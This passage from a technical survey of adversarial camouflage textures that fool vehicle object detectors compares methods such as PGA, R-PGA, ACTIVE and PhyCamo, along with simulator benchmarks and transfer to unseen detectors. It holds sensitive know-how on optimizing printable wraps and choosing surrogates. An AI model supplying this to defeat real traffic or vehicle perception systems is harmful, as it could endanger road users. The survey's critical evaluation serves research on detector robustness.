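| ACTIVE | 58.0 | 15.5 |
| RAUCA | 44.3 | 11.0 |
| PGA | 22.9 | 5.9 |

PGA performs best in both columns, but its lead over RAUCA shrinks from 21 points to 5 when the textures cover the whole car. Its advantage therefore comes mostly from making better use of a small area.

PGA was weaker when the camera was lower, leaving Faster R-CNN with an AP of 21.01% when the camera looked down at 20 degrees, compared with 4.62% at 30 degrees and zero at 60. The 20-degree camera was the lowest in this test. At a distance of 10 meters, it is roughly 3.5 meters above the car, which is higher than a camera on the vehicle behind would be.

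PGA also penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce, colors far from the background's main colors, and large changes from the original paint. Raising the weight on these penalties from 0.1 to 1 raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 2.53% to 87.97%, so the attack failed at the higher weight. A pattern that stays close to the car's own paint and its surroundings can apparently do little to fool the detector.

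### R-PGA: separating paint from light

PGA's reconstruction keeps the lighting from the photographs of the car. If the hood reflects half the light that reaches it and the noon sun has a strength of 1.6, the photographs show a brightness of 0.8, and the reconstruction stores that value. Under cloudy light with a strength of 0.6, the real hood would have a brightness of 0.3, but the reconstruction would still show 0.8.

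Lou and colleagues deal with this in R-PGA, the 2026 extension of PGA. Each blob on the car gets an albedo, which is the surface's own color without any lighting, along with values for roughness, metallic shine and the direction it faces. The light that leaves the surface toward the camera is then

$$L_o=\int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

The integral adds up the light *L<sub>i</sub>* arriving from every direction *ω<sub>i</sub>* above the surface. The factor *f<sub>r</sub>*, which depends on albedo, roughness and metallic shine, is the share of that light the surface sends toward the camera. The last factor reduces light that arrives at a shallow angle to the surface. Most of the incoming light comes from an environment map, a panoramic picture of the light around the car, so the program can relight the car by swapping the map. The attack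 changes only the albedo, which is the same from every direction, so it can no longer make the car red from the left and green from the right.

Separating paint from light in this way failed for whole scenes because the edges of an open scene appear in few photographs, and errors in shape, material and lighting compounded until the reconstruction collapsed. R-PGA therefore reconstructs only the car in 3D. A separate image-translation network repaints the background to match the new lighting, using the original background, the change in the car's appearance and the new environment map. R-PGA trains that network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, covering 18 vehicle models in five weather conditions, so it still relies on the simulator for everything around the car.

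### Removing the peaks

The other half of R-PGA deals with the uneven results of optimizing an average over views. Lou and colleagues argue that easy views dominate the early updates and steer the texture toward a solution that updates from hard views can't move it away from. The loss then has sharp peaks at the hard views, so a small change in viewpoint can greatly increase it.

Their remedy keeps a table of difficulty scores. The program divides the possible distances, camera directions, pitches and lighting conditions into bins and gives each bin *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>*, initially 10. Whenever it draws a picture from a bin, it replaces the score with the average of the old score and the new loss. It then chooses the next bin with probability

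$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where the temperature *τ* controls how strongly it favors hard bins. The high starting score makes the program visit every bin several times before it favors any.

Lou and colleagues prove that sampling in this way follows the gradient of

$$J=\tau\log\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{L_i/\tau},\qquad \max_i L_i\;\le\;J\;\le\;\max_i L_i+\tau\log M$$

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss in bin *i* and *M* is the number of bins. Since *J* is never below the worst loss, lowering it pushes the worst case down. The proof treats each score as the current loss, whereas the table holds a running average from earlier versions of the texture.

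The guarantee is weak at the temperature they use, *τ* = 1. If each loss is one picture's confidence, it can't exceed 1, but with only ten bins the upper bound is already 2.3 above the worst loss. In the earlier pair of textures, one gave a confidence of 0.10 from nine directions and 0.95 from the tenth, and the other gave 0.25 from all ten. At *τ* = 1, *J* is 2.53 for the first and 2.55 for the second, so minimizing *J* still favors the texture that fails from one side. At *τ* = 0.5 it would favor the even one. A bin with a score of 0.9 is also only 2.2 times as likely to be sampled as a bin with 0.1. The method gives hard views more weight, but it doesn't come close to optimizing the worst one.

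The measured gains are consistent with this interpretation. The test used 4,320 CARLA images per method, covering six weather conditions and camera angles from level with the car to directly overhead. The team optimized every texture against YOLOv3.

| AP@0.5 | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Mean of six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 0.525 | 0.630 |
| FCA | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.358 |
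| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.255 |
| RAUCA | 0.187 | 0.248 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.121 | 0.194 |
| RAUCA's extension | 0.112 | 0.140 |
| PGA | 0.032 | 0.157 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.068 |

The right-hand column is the plain mean of the six published scores. The averages Lou and colleagues report for the older textures are up to 0.034 lower, so they slightly understate R-PGA's lead.

Removing only the relightable car raised the mean from 0.068 to 0.126, removing only the relit backgrounds raised it to 0.107, and removing only the difficulty table raised it to 0.097. The argument about peaks is the most original part of the paper, but the difficulty table, its remedy for them, contributes the least of the three components. R-PGA beats every older method in the comparison even without the difficulty table.

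PGA easily beats RAUCA's extension on the surrogate but loses to it on the mean of the six detectors, although PGA uses a photographic reconstruction and the extension uses an ordinary mesh and simulator images. PGA's reconstruction has one fixed light, whereas the extension's images cover many kinds of weather.

### Editing photographs without a 3D model

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also avoids the simulator, but does so without a 3D model. It uses Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an add-on network that makes the generator follow extra guidance such as an object's outline. The first stage trains ControlNet to repaint a vehicle in the style of a reference while keeping its pattern of light and dark. The reference is either the strip of background around the vehicle or something common in that kind of scene, such as a building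 for a city street. The second stage adds a loss that makes the detector treat the vehicle as background.

The ground-level tests used 400 COCO photographs of vehicles, including boats and aircraft as well as cars. The team also tested aerial images. In the ground-level tests, Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 fell from 85.6% to 15.0% with the vehicle's surroundings as the reference, and to 16.6% with a scene element. Two older style-based attacks, which the team adapted from image classifiers, left AP@0.5 between 61.1% and 66.4%. Repainting without the second stage left it at 67.2% and 65.1% respectively for the two references, so the style change alone accounts for over a quarter of the drop.

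PGA's scores are for one pattern seen from all around the car, whereas these scores are for edited images, each with its own pattern. The image-editing paper lists its lack of 3D geometry, materials and viewpoint changes as a limitation. Its method uses lightness as a stand-in for shading, but a dark patch on a door may be a shadow, a curve or dark paint. Matching the immediate surroundings works less well at ground level, where the strip around a car may include distant buildings and sky.

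The approach uses real cars in real light, without reconstruction errors. It may be a useful source of ideas for paint schemes, but turning one of its pictures into a wrap would need the 3D step it leaves out.

### Whether reconstruction closes the gap

The main results for PGA and R-PGA don't show whether starting from a real car helps, because Lou and colleagues reconstructed a CARLA car from CARLA images for both comparisons. They did so to be fair to methods that depend on the simulator. The tests do show that splatting gives the optimizer a good model of a car.

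*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using flat patches. Yuan and Zhang photographed and reconstructed seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, then optimized a patch for each and inserted it into the reconstruction. They printed each patch, stuck it on the real object, took new photographs and rendered the reconstruction from the same camera positions. As a baseline, they warped the patch to fit each view and pasted it onto the rendered picture. The table gives the share of pictures in which the patch fooled an image classifier.

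| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Reconstruction | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| All pictures | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The overall agreement is almost perfect, and the reconstruction correctly predicts that the patch fails from a steep angle, where the pasted patch gives a badly wrong result. But beyond three meters, the reconstruction overstates the attack by 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction and the camera position matter more when the object fills few pixels. A car is larger than a stop sign, so this error would begin farther away, but cameras in traffic often capture cars from tens of meters. A texture optimized inside the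 reconstruction could do worse than these fixed patches, because the optimizer can exploit the reconstruction's errors.

The reconstruction does not model the remaining steps, such as printing. An albedo can take any value from 0 to 1, but black ink still reflects some light and white vinyl absorbs some. If the optimized pattern places 0.95 beside 0.05 and the printer can produce only 0.80 and 0.12, the contrast falls from 0.90 to 0.68. PGA addresses this with a penalty for unprintable colors, while R-PGA's stated objective contains only the detection loss.

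The printed texture's gloss also has to match the gloss in the reconstruction. PGA reconstructs highlights on the car's original paint and then covers that paint with stickers, which may be duller. R-PGA partly solves this, perhaps by accident. It marks the area to repaint by putting plain stickers on the car before photographing it, so the roughness it recovers there is that of sticker vinyl. This helps only if the final print has the same finish.

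Reconstruction removes much of the error in the car's shape and surroundings. The remaining error comes mostly from the lighting model and the print, and it may be large. With R-PGA's texture, YOLOv3's AP was 0.023 in CARLA and 0.284 on a printed scale model, although the two tests used different distances and angles.

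## What driving-simulator tests can and cannot show

Most of the scores in the last three sections come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on Unreal Engine 4. CARLA includes ready-made towns, more than 40 vehicle models, and controls for the sun, fog, rain and cameras, so a research team can photograph a painted car thousands of times without printing anything. Published scores for the same texture differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how each team sets up its test.

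### The usual test

The car is nearly always CARLA's Audi E-Tron, an electric SUV. Researchers place it at random spots in one of the simulator's towns and move a virtual camera around it through a grid of distances, elevations and directions. A second virtual camera labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows, which gives the car's exact outline. The researchers then run the detector on each picture and calculate AP@0.5 for the "car" class with plain paint and with each texture.

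The table compares the grids of four studies: ACTIVE, the extension of RAUCA, gradient calibration and the benchmark PADetBench. At an elevation of 0° the camera is level with the car, and at 90° it is directly overhead.

| Study | Pictures per texture | Distance | Elevation | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto (ACTIVE) | 7,200 | 5 to 15 m | 0° to 45° | 12 |
| Zhou and colleagues (RAUCA's extension) | up to 8,192 | 2.5 to 22.5 m | 0° to 90° | 8 |
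| Liang and colleagues (gradient calibration) | about 1,440 per distance and weather | 5 to 15 m | 0° to 60° | about 180 |
| Lian and colleagues (PADetBench) | 7,200 | five distances | two elevations | 8 |

Zhou and colleagues combined 16 settings of sun height and fog with four places and 128 camera positions. They discarded the pictures in which something hid the car completely, which left 7,687 pictures.

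The choice of elevations matters a lot. A windshield camera 1.4 meters above the road, aimed at the middle of a car 10 meters ahead, is angled down only about 4 degrees. A camera on a six-meter pole at the same distance is angled down about 28 degrees. Liang and colleagues give separate scores for each elevation, at sunset and from 10 meters.

| YOLOv3 AP@0.5 (%) | 0° | 5° | 10° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
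| Plain paint | 97.57 | 99.23 | 99.56 | 96.24 | 45.30 |
| FCA | 93.37 | 73.48 | 64.09 | 39.78 | 3.31 |
| DTA | 76.80 | 64.09 | 60.22 | 56.91 | 0.55 |
| ACTIVE | 65.19 | 66.30 | 36.46 | 19.34 | 0.00 |
| RAUCA | 38.67 | 23.20 | 4.97 | 13.81 | 0.00 |

FCA does almost nothing at a camera elevation of 0° and hides the car almost completely at 60°, where YOLOv3 also misses more than half of the plain cars. Its average over all eight elevations in the test, 52.56%, does not represent its effect at either elevation. A test grid with many high cameras makes most of these textures look more effective than they would be on the road.

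### Rendering FCA's texture again in Unreal Engine

The best-known warning about simulated results comes from Suryanto's team. They took the published DAS and FCA textures, which their makers had optimized for the E-Tron in CARLA's Town10, and scored each one twice with YOLOv3. The first score came from the attack's own pipeline, which draws the car with a mesh renderer and pastes it onto a CARLA background. For the second, Unreal Engine drew the whole scene, including the textured car, shadows, and reflections. The team also ran both tests on DTA and ACTIVE.

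| YOLOv3 AP@0.5 (%) | Own pipeline | Inside Unreal Engine | Drop from plain car, own pipeline | Drop from plain car, Unreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | not tested | 99.57 | | |
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 | 47.5 | 7.3 |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 | 82.7 | 57.6 |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 | 98.3 | 92.3 |

FCA lost about 85% of its effect, and YOLOv3 detected the FCA-camouflaged car with high confidence. Suryanto's team blames reflections on the E-Tron's metallic paint. The reflections covered most of the pattern, and the mesh renderer cannot draw them. The team attributes DAS's weakness to its partial coverage and DTA's loss to placing the pattern inaccurately.

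The explanation for FCA's result is plausible, but the test changes several things at once. Unreal Engine requires a flat UV map, and converting FCA's per-triangle colors to that format stretches the pattern, which could also weaken it.

A test by Zhou and colleagues supports the reflection theory, though. They gave the car a vinyl-like surface with no metallic shine and few highlights. FCA's texture lowered YOLOv3's AP on that car from 0.591 to 0.357, a 40% reduction, compared with 7% on Suryanto's metallic car. Zhou's test also includes overhead views, which favor FCA, so the finish may not explain the whole difference. If the finish explains much of it, Suryanto's result applies more to glossy wraps than to matte ones.

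The re-rendering test also lacks a control, because the plain car was scored only in Unreal Engine and never pasted onto the same backgrounds with the mesh renderer. A flatly lit car on a sunset street may be harder to detect whatever its paint, in which case some of the 47.5 points in FCA's own pipeline did not come from its texture.

ACTIVE's small loss is good evidence that its learned renderer imitates Unreal Engine accurately, but it can't show how well the texture would work on a real street.

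### One texture, several scores

FCA, DTA and ACTIVE are the usual baselines for new methods, so several teams have tested them on the same simulated car, using detectors with the same name.

| YOLOv3 AP@0.5 (%) | Plain | Random | FCA | DTA | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto | 90.67 | 70.01 | 76.92 | 33.33 | 19.52 |
| Lyu and colleagues (CNCA) | 71.2 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 52.1 | 47.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 16 weather types not used in optimization | 59.1 | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.6 | 17.6 |
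| Liang and colleagues | 90.17 | not tested | 52.56 | 54.49 | 32.18 |

Part of the spread comes from the plain car's score. Zhou and colleagues include overhead views, darkness and heavy rain, in which YOLOv3 often misses an ordinary car. These conditions lower every score, so a texture can reduce AP by less. Suppose a texture hides the car in half of the pictures where the detector would otherwise find it. AP then falls by about 50 points if the detector finds every plain car, but by about 30 if it finds only 60% of them.

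Dividing by the plain car's score corrects for differences in that score between studies, but the studies still disagree. ACTIVE reduces the score by 78% in its own study, 34% in CNCA's, 70% in Zhou and colleagues' and 64% in Liang and colleagues'. FCA reduces it by 15%, 18%, 40% and 42% in the same studies, respectively.

The gap between the CNCA study and RAUCA's extension is the most surprising because both came from the same laboratory. Both tested the published ACTIVE texture on the E-Tron against YOLOv3 from the same software toolkit, yet the AP was 47.3% in one test and 17.6% in the other. The original RAUCA study, also from that laboratory, found about 44%.

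The laboratory changed its simulator settings between these tests. The extension's pictures have fewer dark scenes than the original RAUCA pictures, more varied camera positions, and a sticker surface instead of glossy paint. CNCA's optimization set has 40,960 pictures, the same number as the original RAUCA set, so it was probably made with the older settings. Those settings more often hide any pattern in darkness or behind reflections, which would explain most of the gap.

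Changing only the weather or time of day can shift a texture's score by more than 20 points. Liang and colleagues found that FCA's texture left an AP of 52.56% at sunset, 66.99% at noon and 73.55% at night. With ACTIVE's texture, AP ranged from 26.87% in fog to 50.28% at noon. Liang and colleagues ran their main comparisons at sunset, when FCA, DTA and RAUCA all had their best results, meaning the lowest AP. RAUCA's AP more than doubled from 13.19% at sunset to 29.63% at noon.

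The teams also place the textures differently. Suryanto's team let Unreal Engine project the DTA and ACTIVE tiles onto the car, while Liang's team converted every texture to one standard UV map and allowed paint only inside a fixed mask. DTA does worse than FCA only in the test by Liang's team, which suggests that the conversion may have hurt DTA's tile.

Even the texture differs between tests of DTA. Suryanto's team optimized a new one for the E-Tron, using YOLOv3 as the surrogate and ACTIVE's improved renderer instead of DTA's own. Lyu's and Zhou's teams used the published pattern, which came from a study that used a simulated Toyota Camry. DTA's 63% reduction in Suryanto's test and 27% reduction in CNCA's therefore come from two different patterns.

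The detectors may differ slightly too. Suryanto's team ran a TensorFlow version of YOLOv3, while the other three teams used the version in MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors. ACTIVE's makers optimized it against the TensorFlow version, so the MMDetection version is not quite the network it was designed to fool. Suryanto's team also set a confidence threshold of 0.30. A team that kept boxes below that threshold could calculate a higher AP from the same detector's output.

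ACTIVE beats DTA and FCA in all four tests and in the R-PGA study, and DTA usually beats FCA. These rankings are probably real, but a ten-point difference between scores from different papers means very little.

### What random and ordinary patterns achieve

A detector may miss an unusual car just because it is unusual. Suryanto's team measured this with a random pattern and a "naive" pattern, ordinary camouflage that was not optimized against a detector. Against YOLOv3, the random pattern lowered AP from 90.67% to 70.01%, and the ordinary camouflage lowered it to 60.26%.

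Compared with these controls, only DTA and ACTIVE clearly benefited from optimization, beating ordinary camouflage by 27 and 41 points. CAMOU's searched mosaic scored 59.20% and the Enlarge-and-Repeat mosaic 58.02%, so neither improved on ordinary camouflage by more than about two points. Ordinary camouflage also did better than both of them against Faster R-CNN. DAS and FCA did worse than the random pattern. For ACTIVE, the 41-point gain is a fairer measure of the optimization's effect than the 71-point drop from plain paint.

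Random patterns also differ between studies. Suryanto's removed about 21 points, while those in the CNCA study and RAUCA's extension removed 7 and 5. A coarse, high-contrast mosaic is likely to disturb a detector more than fine noise. Liang and colleagues tested no random pattern in their comparison. This hardly matters for their own texture, because no random pattern in these tests brings AP close to 2%, but it makes FCA's and DTA's results there hard to interpret.

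### PADetBench: many attacks under identical conditions

PADetBench avoids many of these problems by testing every texture under the same conditions. Lian and colleagues collected 48 detectors and 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs. For each attack on vehicles or people, CARLA rendered the same 7,200 views, covering three objects, ten kinds of weather, eight directions, two elevations, five distances and three places. A clean set and a set with random noise serve as controls.

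The vehicle results vary enormously between detectors.

| AP@0.5 | Plain | Random noise | CAMOU | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.772 | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| DETR | 0.636 | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.812 | 0.744 |
| YOLOv6 | 0.907 | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.747 |
| YOLOv7 | 0.906 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.762 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.929 | 0.791 | 0.740 | 0.761 |

Lian and colleagues single out ACTIVE as a strong attack, with success rates above 70% against some detectors, while other attacks stay below 20%. That agrees with the four-way comparison above. ACTIVE's lead over CAMOU is much less certain. CAMOU lagged far behind in Suryanto's tests, but in PADetBench the two were almost tied on the detectors ATSS and GFL, and CAMOU did better on YOLOv8 and DETR. PADetBench also does not include RAUCA or the textures made from reconstructed scenes, so it can't show which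 current method is best.

The ranking of detectors is clearer. The YOLO models, RTMDet and a version of RetinaNet with an EfficientNet backbone resisted most of the attacks. Against YOLOv5, YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, ACTIVE's texture was only one to three points more effective than random noise. Noise alone cut DETR's AP by more than 80%, so a low AP for DETR is poor evidence that a particular texture works.

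Lian and colleagues checked the ACTIVE paper's results by leaving rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant cameras out of their pictures, then scoring five paint jobs with three detectors. All 15 results were within two points of the published ones, which suggests that simulator tests are repeatable when two teams use the same settings.

Those settings make a large difference, however. ACTIVE's texture lowered YOLOv7's AP from the plain car's 93% to 41% in the reduced test, but only from 90.6% to 76.2% in the full benchmark. Lian and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the original tests were too easy, and they also point to newer detectors as a possible cause.

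The PVT detector moved in the opposite direction, from 51% in the reduced test to 35.5% in the full one. The full benchmark uses a "tiny" version of PVT and ACTIVE used a "small" one, so the change of network may explain more of the drop than the weather does. The same doubt applies to YOLOv7, because ACTIVE used the official release and PADetBench uses another implementation.

Lian and colleagues argue for recall instead of AP as the main measure, since one minus recall is the share of cars the detector misses. In a small test with 100 views spread over a hemisphere around the car, YOLOv5's recall was 1.00 with plain paint and 0.98 with ACTIVE's texture. Faster R-CNN's recall fell from 0.85 to 0.35, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.45.

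An earlier benchmark from 2023 also used CARLA. According to Lian and colleagues, it introduced a method for generating test images and a dataset called DCI, and tested three attacks on three detectors. This shows that such comparisons are possible, but too few attacks and detectors were tested to establish a general ranking.

### The case for simulators

The main advantage of a simulator is that it can produce pictures that are identical except for the car's paint job. Outdoors, a difference of a few points between two paint jobs could easily come from a passing cloud. A simulator also lets researchers change one condition at a time, which is how Liang and colleagues showed that their textures fail mostly at low elevations.

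Simulation is also cheap and safe. The more than 8,000 evaluations in PADetBench ran on 16 consumer graphics cards. A comparable outdoor test would need a full-size wrap for every texture and permission to close a road, and any test in traffic would endanger people. That would be hard to justify for the many textures that fail even in CARLA, so a simulator is a sensible first filter.

Simulator tests can also check a texture against conditions it was not optimized for. Zhou and colleagues tried theirs in 16 new kinds of weather, including heavy rain, wet sunsets and a dust storm. The average AP over six detectors was 0.084, compared with 0.082 in the weather used for optimization, so the texture had not just adapted to the weather it was optimized for.

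### One car, one engine and one surrogate

The new weather still came from CARLA, though, with the same car model and lighting calculation. Both sets of pictures will therefore share any quirk common to CARLA's weather settings and any error in how Unreal Engine draws painted metal. TACO's test on a truck in Unreal Engine 5 is one of the few that don't rely on CARLA.

Researchers had understandable reasons for repeatedly testing the same car. DAS and FCA used the E-Tron, and FCA attacked YOLOv3. Suryanto's team chose the same car, town and detector for a fair comparison. Lyu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues then kept the car and the detector, also citing earlier work. Each choice makes a new paper easier to compare with the last one, but researchers now know far more about one simulated SUV than about other cars.

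A few tests have used other vehicles. Suryanto's team tried ACTIVE's tile on five cars left out of the optimization, including a Jeep Wrangler and a Tesla Model 3. YOLOv3's AP was 22.55% with the tile, compared with 85.98% for plain paint. This 74% reduction is almost as large as the 78% on the E-Tron, which is good evidence that the tile does not depend on one body shape.

Zhou and colleagues got less consistent results. Averaged over six detectors, ACTIVE reduced AP by 71% on the E-Tron, 57% on an Audi A2 and 35% on a Nissan Patrol, each tested in the same 16 combinations of sun and fog. The Patrol was one of the five cars that Suryanto's team had used to optimize the original tile. The comparison is a little uncertain because Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether they reused that tile or made a new one for each vehicle, but in either case the E-Tron result did not predict the Patrol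 result well.

Reliance on one surrogate detector may matter even more. YOLOv3 is not among PADetBench's 48 detectors. A team that tries several loss functions and keeps the one with the lowest YOLOv3 score is partly selecting for that network's weaknesses. Similarly, a team that picks a smoothing weight or a search radius by its score on CARLA's E-Tron is partly selecting for quirks of the simulator. Both practices can make published scores too optimistic, even unintentionally.

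Realistic images do not guarantee that a simulator test is reliable. Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated images in a set of street scenes, all of which come from Unreal Engine. The realism is impressive, but the exercise tests human perception rather than how detectors respond.

A team could reduce these problems with little extra work by setting aside a car, a town and a recent detector, and testing the texture on them only after it is final. The five extra cars in the ACTIVE study come closest to this. A second rendering engine would be a stronger check, since a texture that works in two engines is less likely to depend on the errors of either.

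## Transfer to detectors the texture was not trained on

A low score on YOLOv3 helps an attacker only if the target runs YOLOv3. Camera makers and car manufacturers rarely publish their networks, and a software update can replace a network long after the attacker has printed the wrap. Attackers therefore usually have to train the texture on a public surrogate and rely on it transferring to the target. The texture doesn't have to work on every detector, though, and an attacker who can buy the same camera can test several printed textures on it and keep the best.

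### Why a texture might carry over

Two detectors may fail on the same car because they were trained on the same photographs or because they share a backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Suryanto's team tested twelve detectors, all trained on COCO. Faster R-CNN, SSD, Dynamic R-CNN and Sparse R-CNN all had a ResNet-50 backbone in those tests.

Detectors may also rely on the same parts of a car, which can help or hurt the attack. If two detectors recognize a car by its painted panels, one pattern can confuse both. But paint can't remove the cues used by an unseen detector that relies on unpainted parts, such as windows or the tires that Liang and colleagues blame for weak results at low camera angles.

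Some apparent transfer is only the detector's reaction to an odd-looking car. Deformable DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of a picture to each other. Its AP@0.5 was 83.83% on Suryanto's plain cars, 47.77% with a random pattern and 14.69% with ACTIVE's tile. The random pattern therefore caused a drop just over half as large as the tile's. On YOLOv7, the tile lowered AP@0.5 by 51 points and the random pattern lowered it by only 7.

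### Another detector, another car or another scene

Good transfer may mean that a texture worked on a different detector, on a different car, or in a different place or weather. ACTIVE's broadest test changes the car, the scene and the detector together. Comparing it with ACTIVE's test on the Audi E-Tron helps separate the effects of these changes. The table shows how much each tile reduced AP@0.5 relative to plain paint.

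| Test | ACTIVE | DTA |
|---|---|---|
| E-Tron, YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 78% | 63% |
| Five new cars in new places, YOLOv3 | 74% | 63% |
| E-Tron, SSD | 64% | 48% |
| E-Tron, Faster R-CNN | 53% | 46% |
| E-Tron, Mask R-CNN | 52% | 47% |

Changing only the detector cost both tiles much more than changing the cars and places did.

Suryanto's team optimized DTA's tile on the E-Tron alone, but it kept its full effect on the new cars, so a repeated tile seems to transfer between cars even when it is optimized on only one. The team also put the tiles on a truck and a Volkswagen bus, and ACTIVE's tile again lowered detection more than the older patterns did.

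There is less evidence for UV textures. Zhou and colleagues report strong results on an Audi A2, a Nissan Patrol, a boat and a plane, with AP averaging 11% to 19% over six detectors, but they optimized a new texture for each. Their results show that the method works on other vehicles, but not whether a single texture does. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reuses its SUV texture on other vehicles with only a new UV mapping, but it shows example pictures of the result and gives no success rates.

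*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) found a similar pattern in bird's-eye-view detectors, which convert camera images into a map seen from above. Its camouflage still shifted the predicted boxes when applied to other types of vehicle, but it shifted them by at most 0.13 meters on another detector. New weather is the easiest change for a texture to withstand, at least in CARLA, where it barely affected RAUCA's extension.

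### Scores on unseen detectors

The next table gives the main results as AP@0.5 in percent, with plain paint first and the texture second in each cell. The surrogate is YOLOv3 in every row. One-stage detectors predict boxes in a single pass, without the separate proposal step of two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. RAUCA's row comes from the test in new weather.

| Texture | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Unseen one-stage | Unseen two-stage | Unseen transformer |
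|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE, E-Tron | 90.7 → 19.5 | SSD 92.2 → 33.6 | Faster R-CNN 87.8 → 41.7; Mask R-CNN 94.3 → 45.1 | not tested |
| ACTIVE, five new cars | 86.0 → 22.6 | YOLOv7 92.5 → 41.6 | Dynamic R-CNN 83.2 → 30.4; Sparse R-CNN 82.6 → 42.0 | Deformable DETR 83.8 → 14.7; PVT 88.6 → 51.5 |
| CNCA | 71.2 → 48.5 | YOLOF 82.4 → 53.8 | Dynamic R-CNN 77.8 → 53.6; Sparse R-CNN 78.6 → 47.0; Faster R-CNN 77.1 → 50.4 | Deformable DETR 80.3 → 43.6 |
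| RAUCA's extension | 59.1 → 1.2 | YOLOX 82.8 → 18.7 | Dynamic R-CNN 77.1 → 11.3; Sparse R-CNN 67.2 → 8.3; Faster R-CNN 77.4 → 6.8 | Deformable DETR 73.9 → 4.3 |
| Gradient calibration | 90.2 → 2.2 | YOLOX 95.3 → 22.7 | Faster R-CNN 95.7 → 14.6; Mask R-CNN 97.7 → 28.1 | DETR 97.6 → 6.3; PVT 90.4 → 28.3 |

All the textures transfer to some extent. Gradient calibration reduces AP by 98% on the surrogate, 94% on DETR, 85% on Faster R-CNN, 76% on YOLOX, 71% on Mask R-CNN and 69% on PVT. RAUCA's extension transfers least well to YOLOX, where it reduces AP by 77%. ACTIVE transfers least well to PVT, which keeps more than half of its score.

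Among the transformers, DETR and Deformable DETR are some of the easiest targets in the table, while PVT is one of the hardest. Suryanto's team was surprised that transformers were vulnerable at all, since earlier work had found them hard to fool with attacks made on convolutional networks, the older type that processes a picture in small neighborhoods. DETR's results are weak evidence for transfer, though, because it also reacts strongly to random noise.

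CNCA has almost no gap between its surrogate and unseen detectors. Its texture reduced AP by 32% on the surrogate, YOLOv3, and by 31% to 46% on the others. The attack is weak on all of them, so the small gap isn't a sign of unusually good transfer. In the same test, Lyu and colleagues measured a mean AP over all six detectors of 49.5% for CNCA, 50.4% for ACTIVE and 67.8% for a random texture. CNCA is negligibly stronger than ACTIVE, but its texture looks more natural.

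A texture's score on the surrogate can be a poor guide to its score on other detectors. When Zhou and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty from RAUCA's extension, AP rose only from 1.0% to 3.8% on YOLOv3, the surrogate, but from 13.4% to 29.8% on YOLOX and from 8.5% to 18.6% on Faster R-CNN. The fine speckle that the penalty suppresses probably exploits details that matter to YOLOv3 and to few other networks. YOLOv3's AP was already so close to zero that it hardly reflected the weaker attack.

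*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports that its attack, using Faster R-CNN and ViTDet as surrogates, reduced AP@0.5 by at least 47.1% on unseen detectors. However, the attack makes a separate pattern for each picture, which is easier than making one pattern that works for all pictures.

### PhyCamo: attacking an image encoder

Zhang, Chen and colleagues try to improve transfer directly in *PhyCamo* (AAAI 2025). They argue that earlier attacks pick up noise specific to the surrogate and overfit to it. Their method adds a loss on an image encoder, a network that summarizes a picture's content as a list of numbers called an embedding.

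The loss uses contrastive learning, which pulls some pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart. It compares three pictures of the same scene: *x*<sub>adv</sub> with the textured car, *x* with the ordinary car, and *x*<sub>ref</sub> with no car. An image-restoration tool can produce the empty scene. The aim is to make the textured car's picture resemble the empty road to the encoder:

$$L_{emb}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\operatorname{sim}(e(x_{adv}),e(x))}{\tau}\Big)-\exp\!\Big(\frac{\operatorname{sim}(e(x_{adv}),e(x_{ref}))}{\tau}\Big)$$

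Here *e* is the encoder, sim is cosine similarity (1 for embeddings that point the same way) and *τ* is a scaling constant. If *τ* is 0.5 and the textured car's picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the ordinary picture and 0.3 to the empty one, the loss is 6.05 − 1.82 = 4.23. If the texture changes the similarities to 0.5 and 0.7, the loss falls to 2.72 − 4.06 = −1.34. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which is probably a sign error, because minimizing that version would pull the textured car toward the ordinary one.

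PhyCamo applies random transformations to each picture before the encoder processes it, then reverses them in the embedding, so that the texture relies less on the surrogate's quirks. This gives little advantage to patterns that work only in one exact alignment with the network. PhyCamo also changes the brightness of the training pictures, and it imitates a more distant camera by shrinking them and having a diffusion model fill in the margins. A separate loss reduces the overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

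PhyCamo optimized textures against four surrogates and tested each on six detectors, using the same CARLA pictures as DAS. The table shows its attack success rates. The rates include cars that the detector misses even in plain paint, so the first row gives the rate without any attack.

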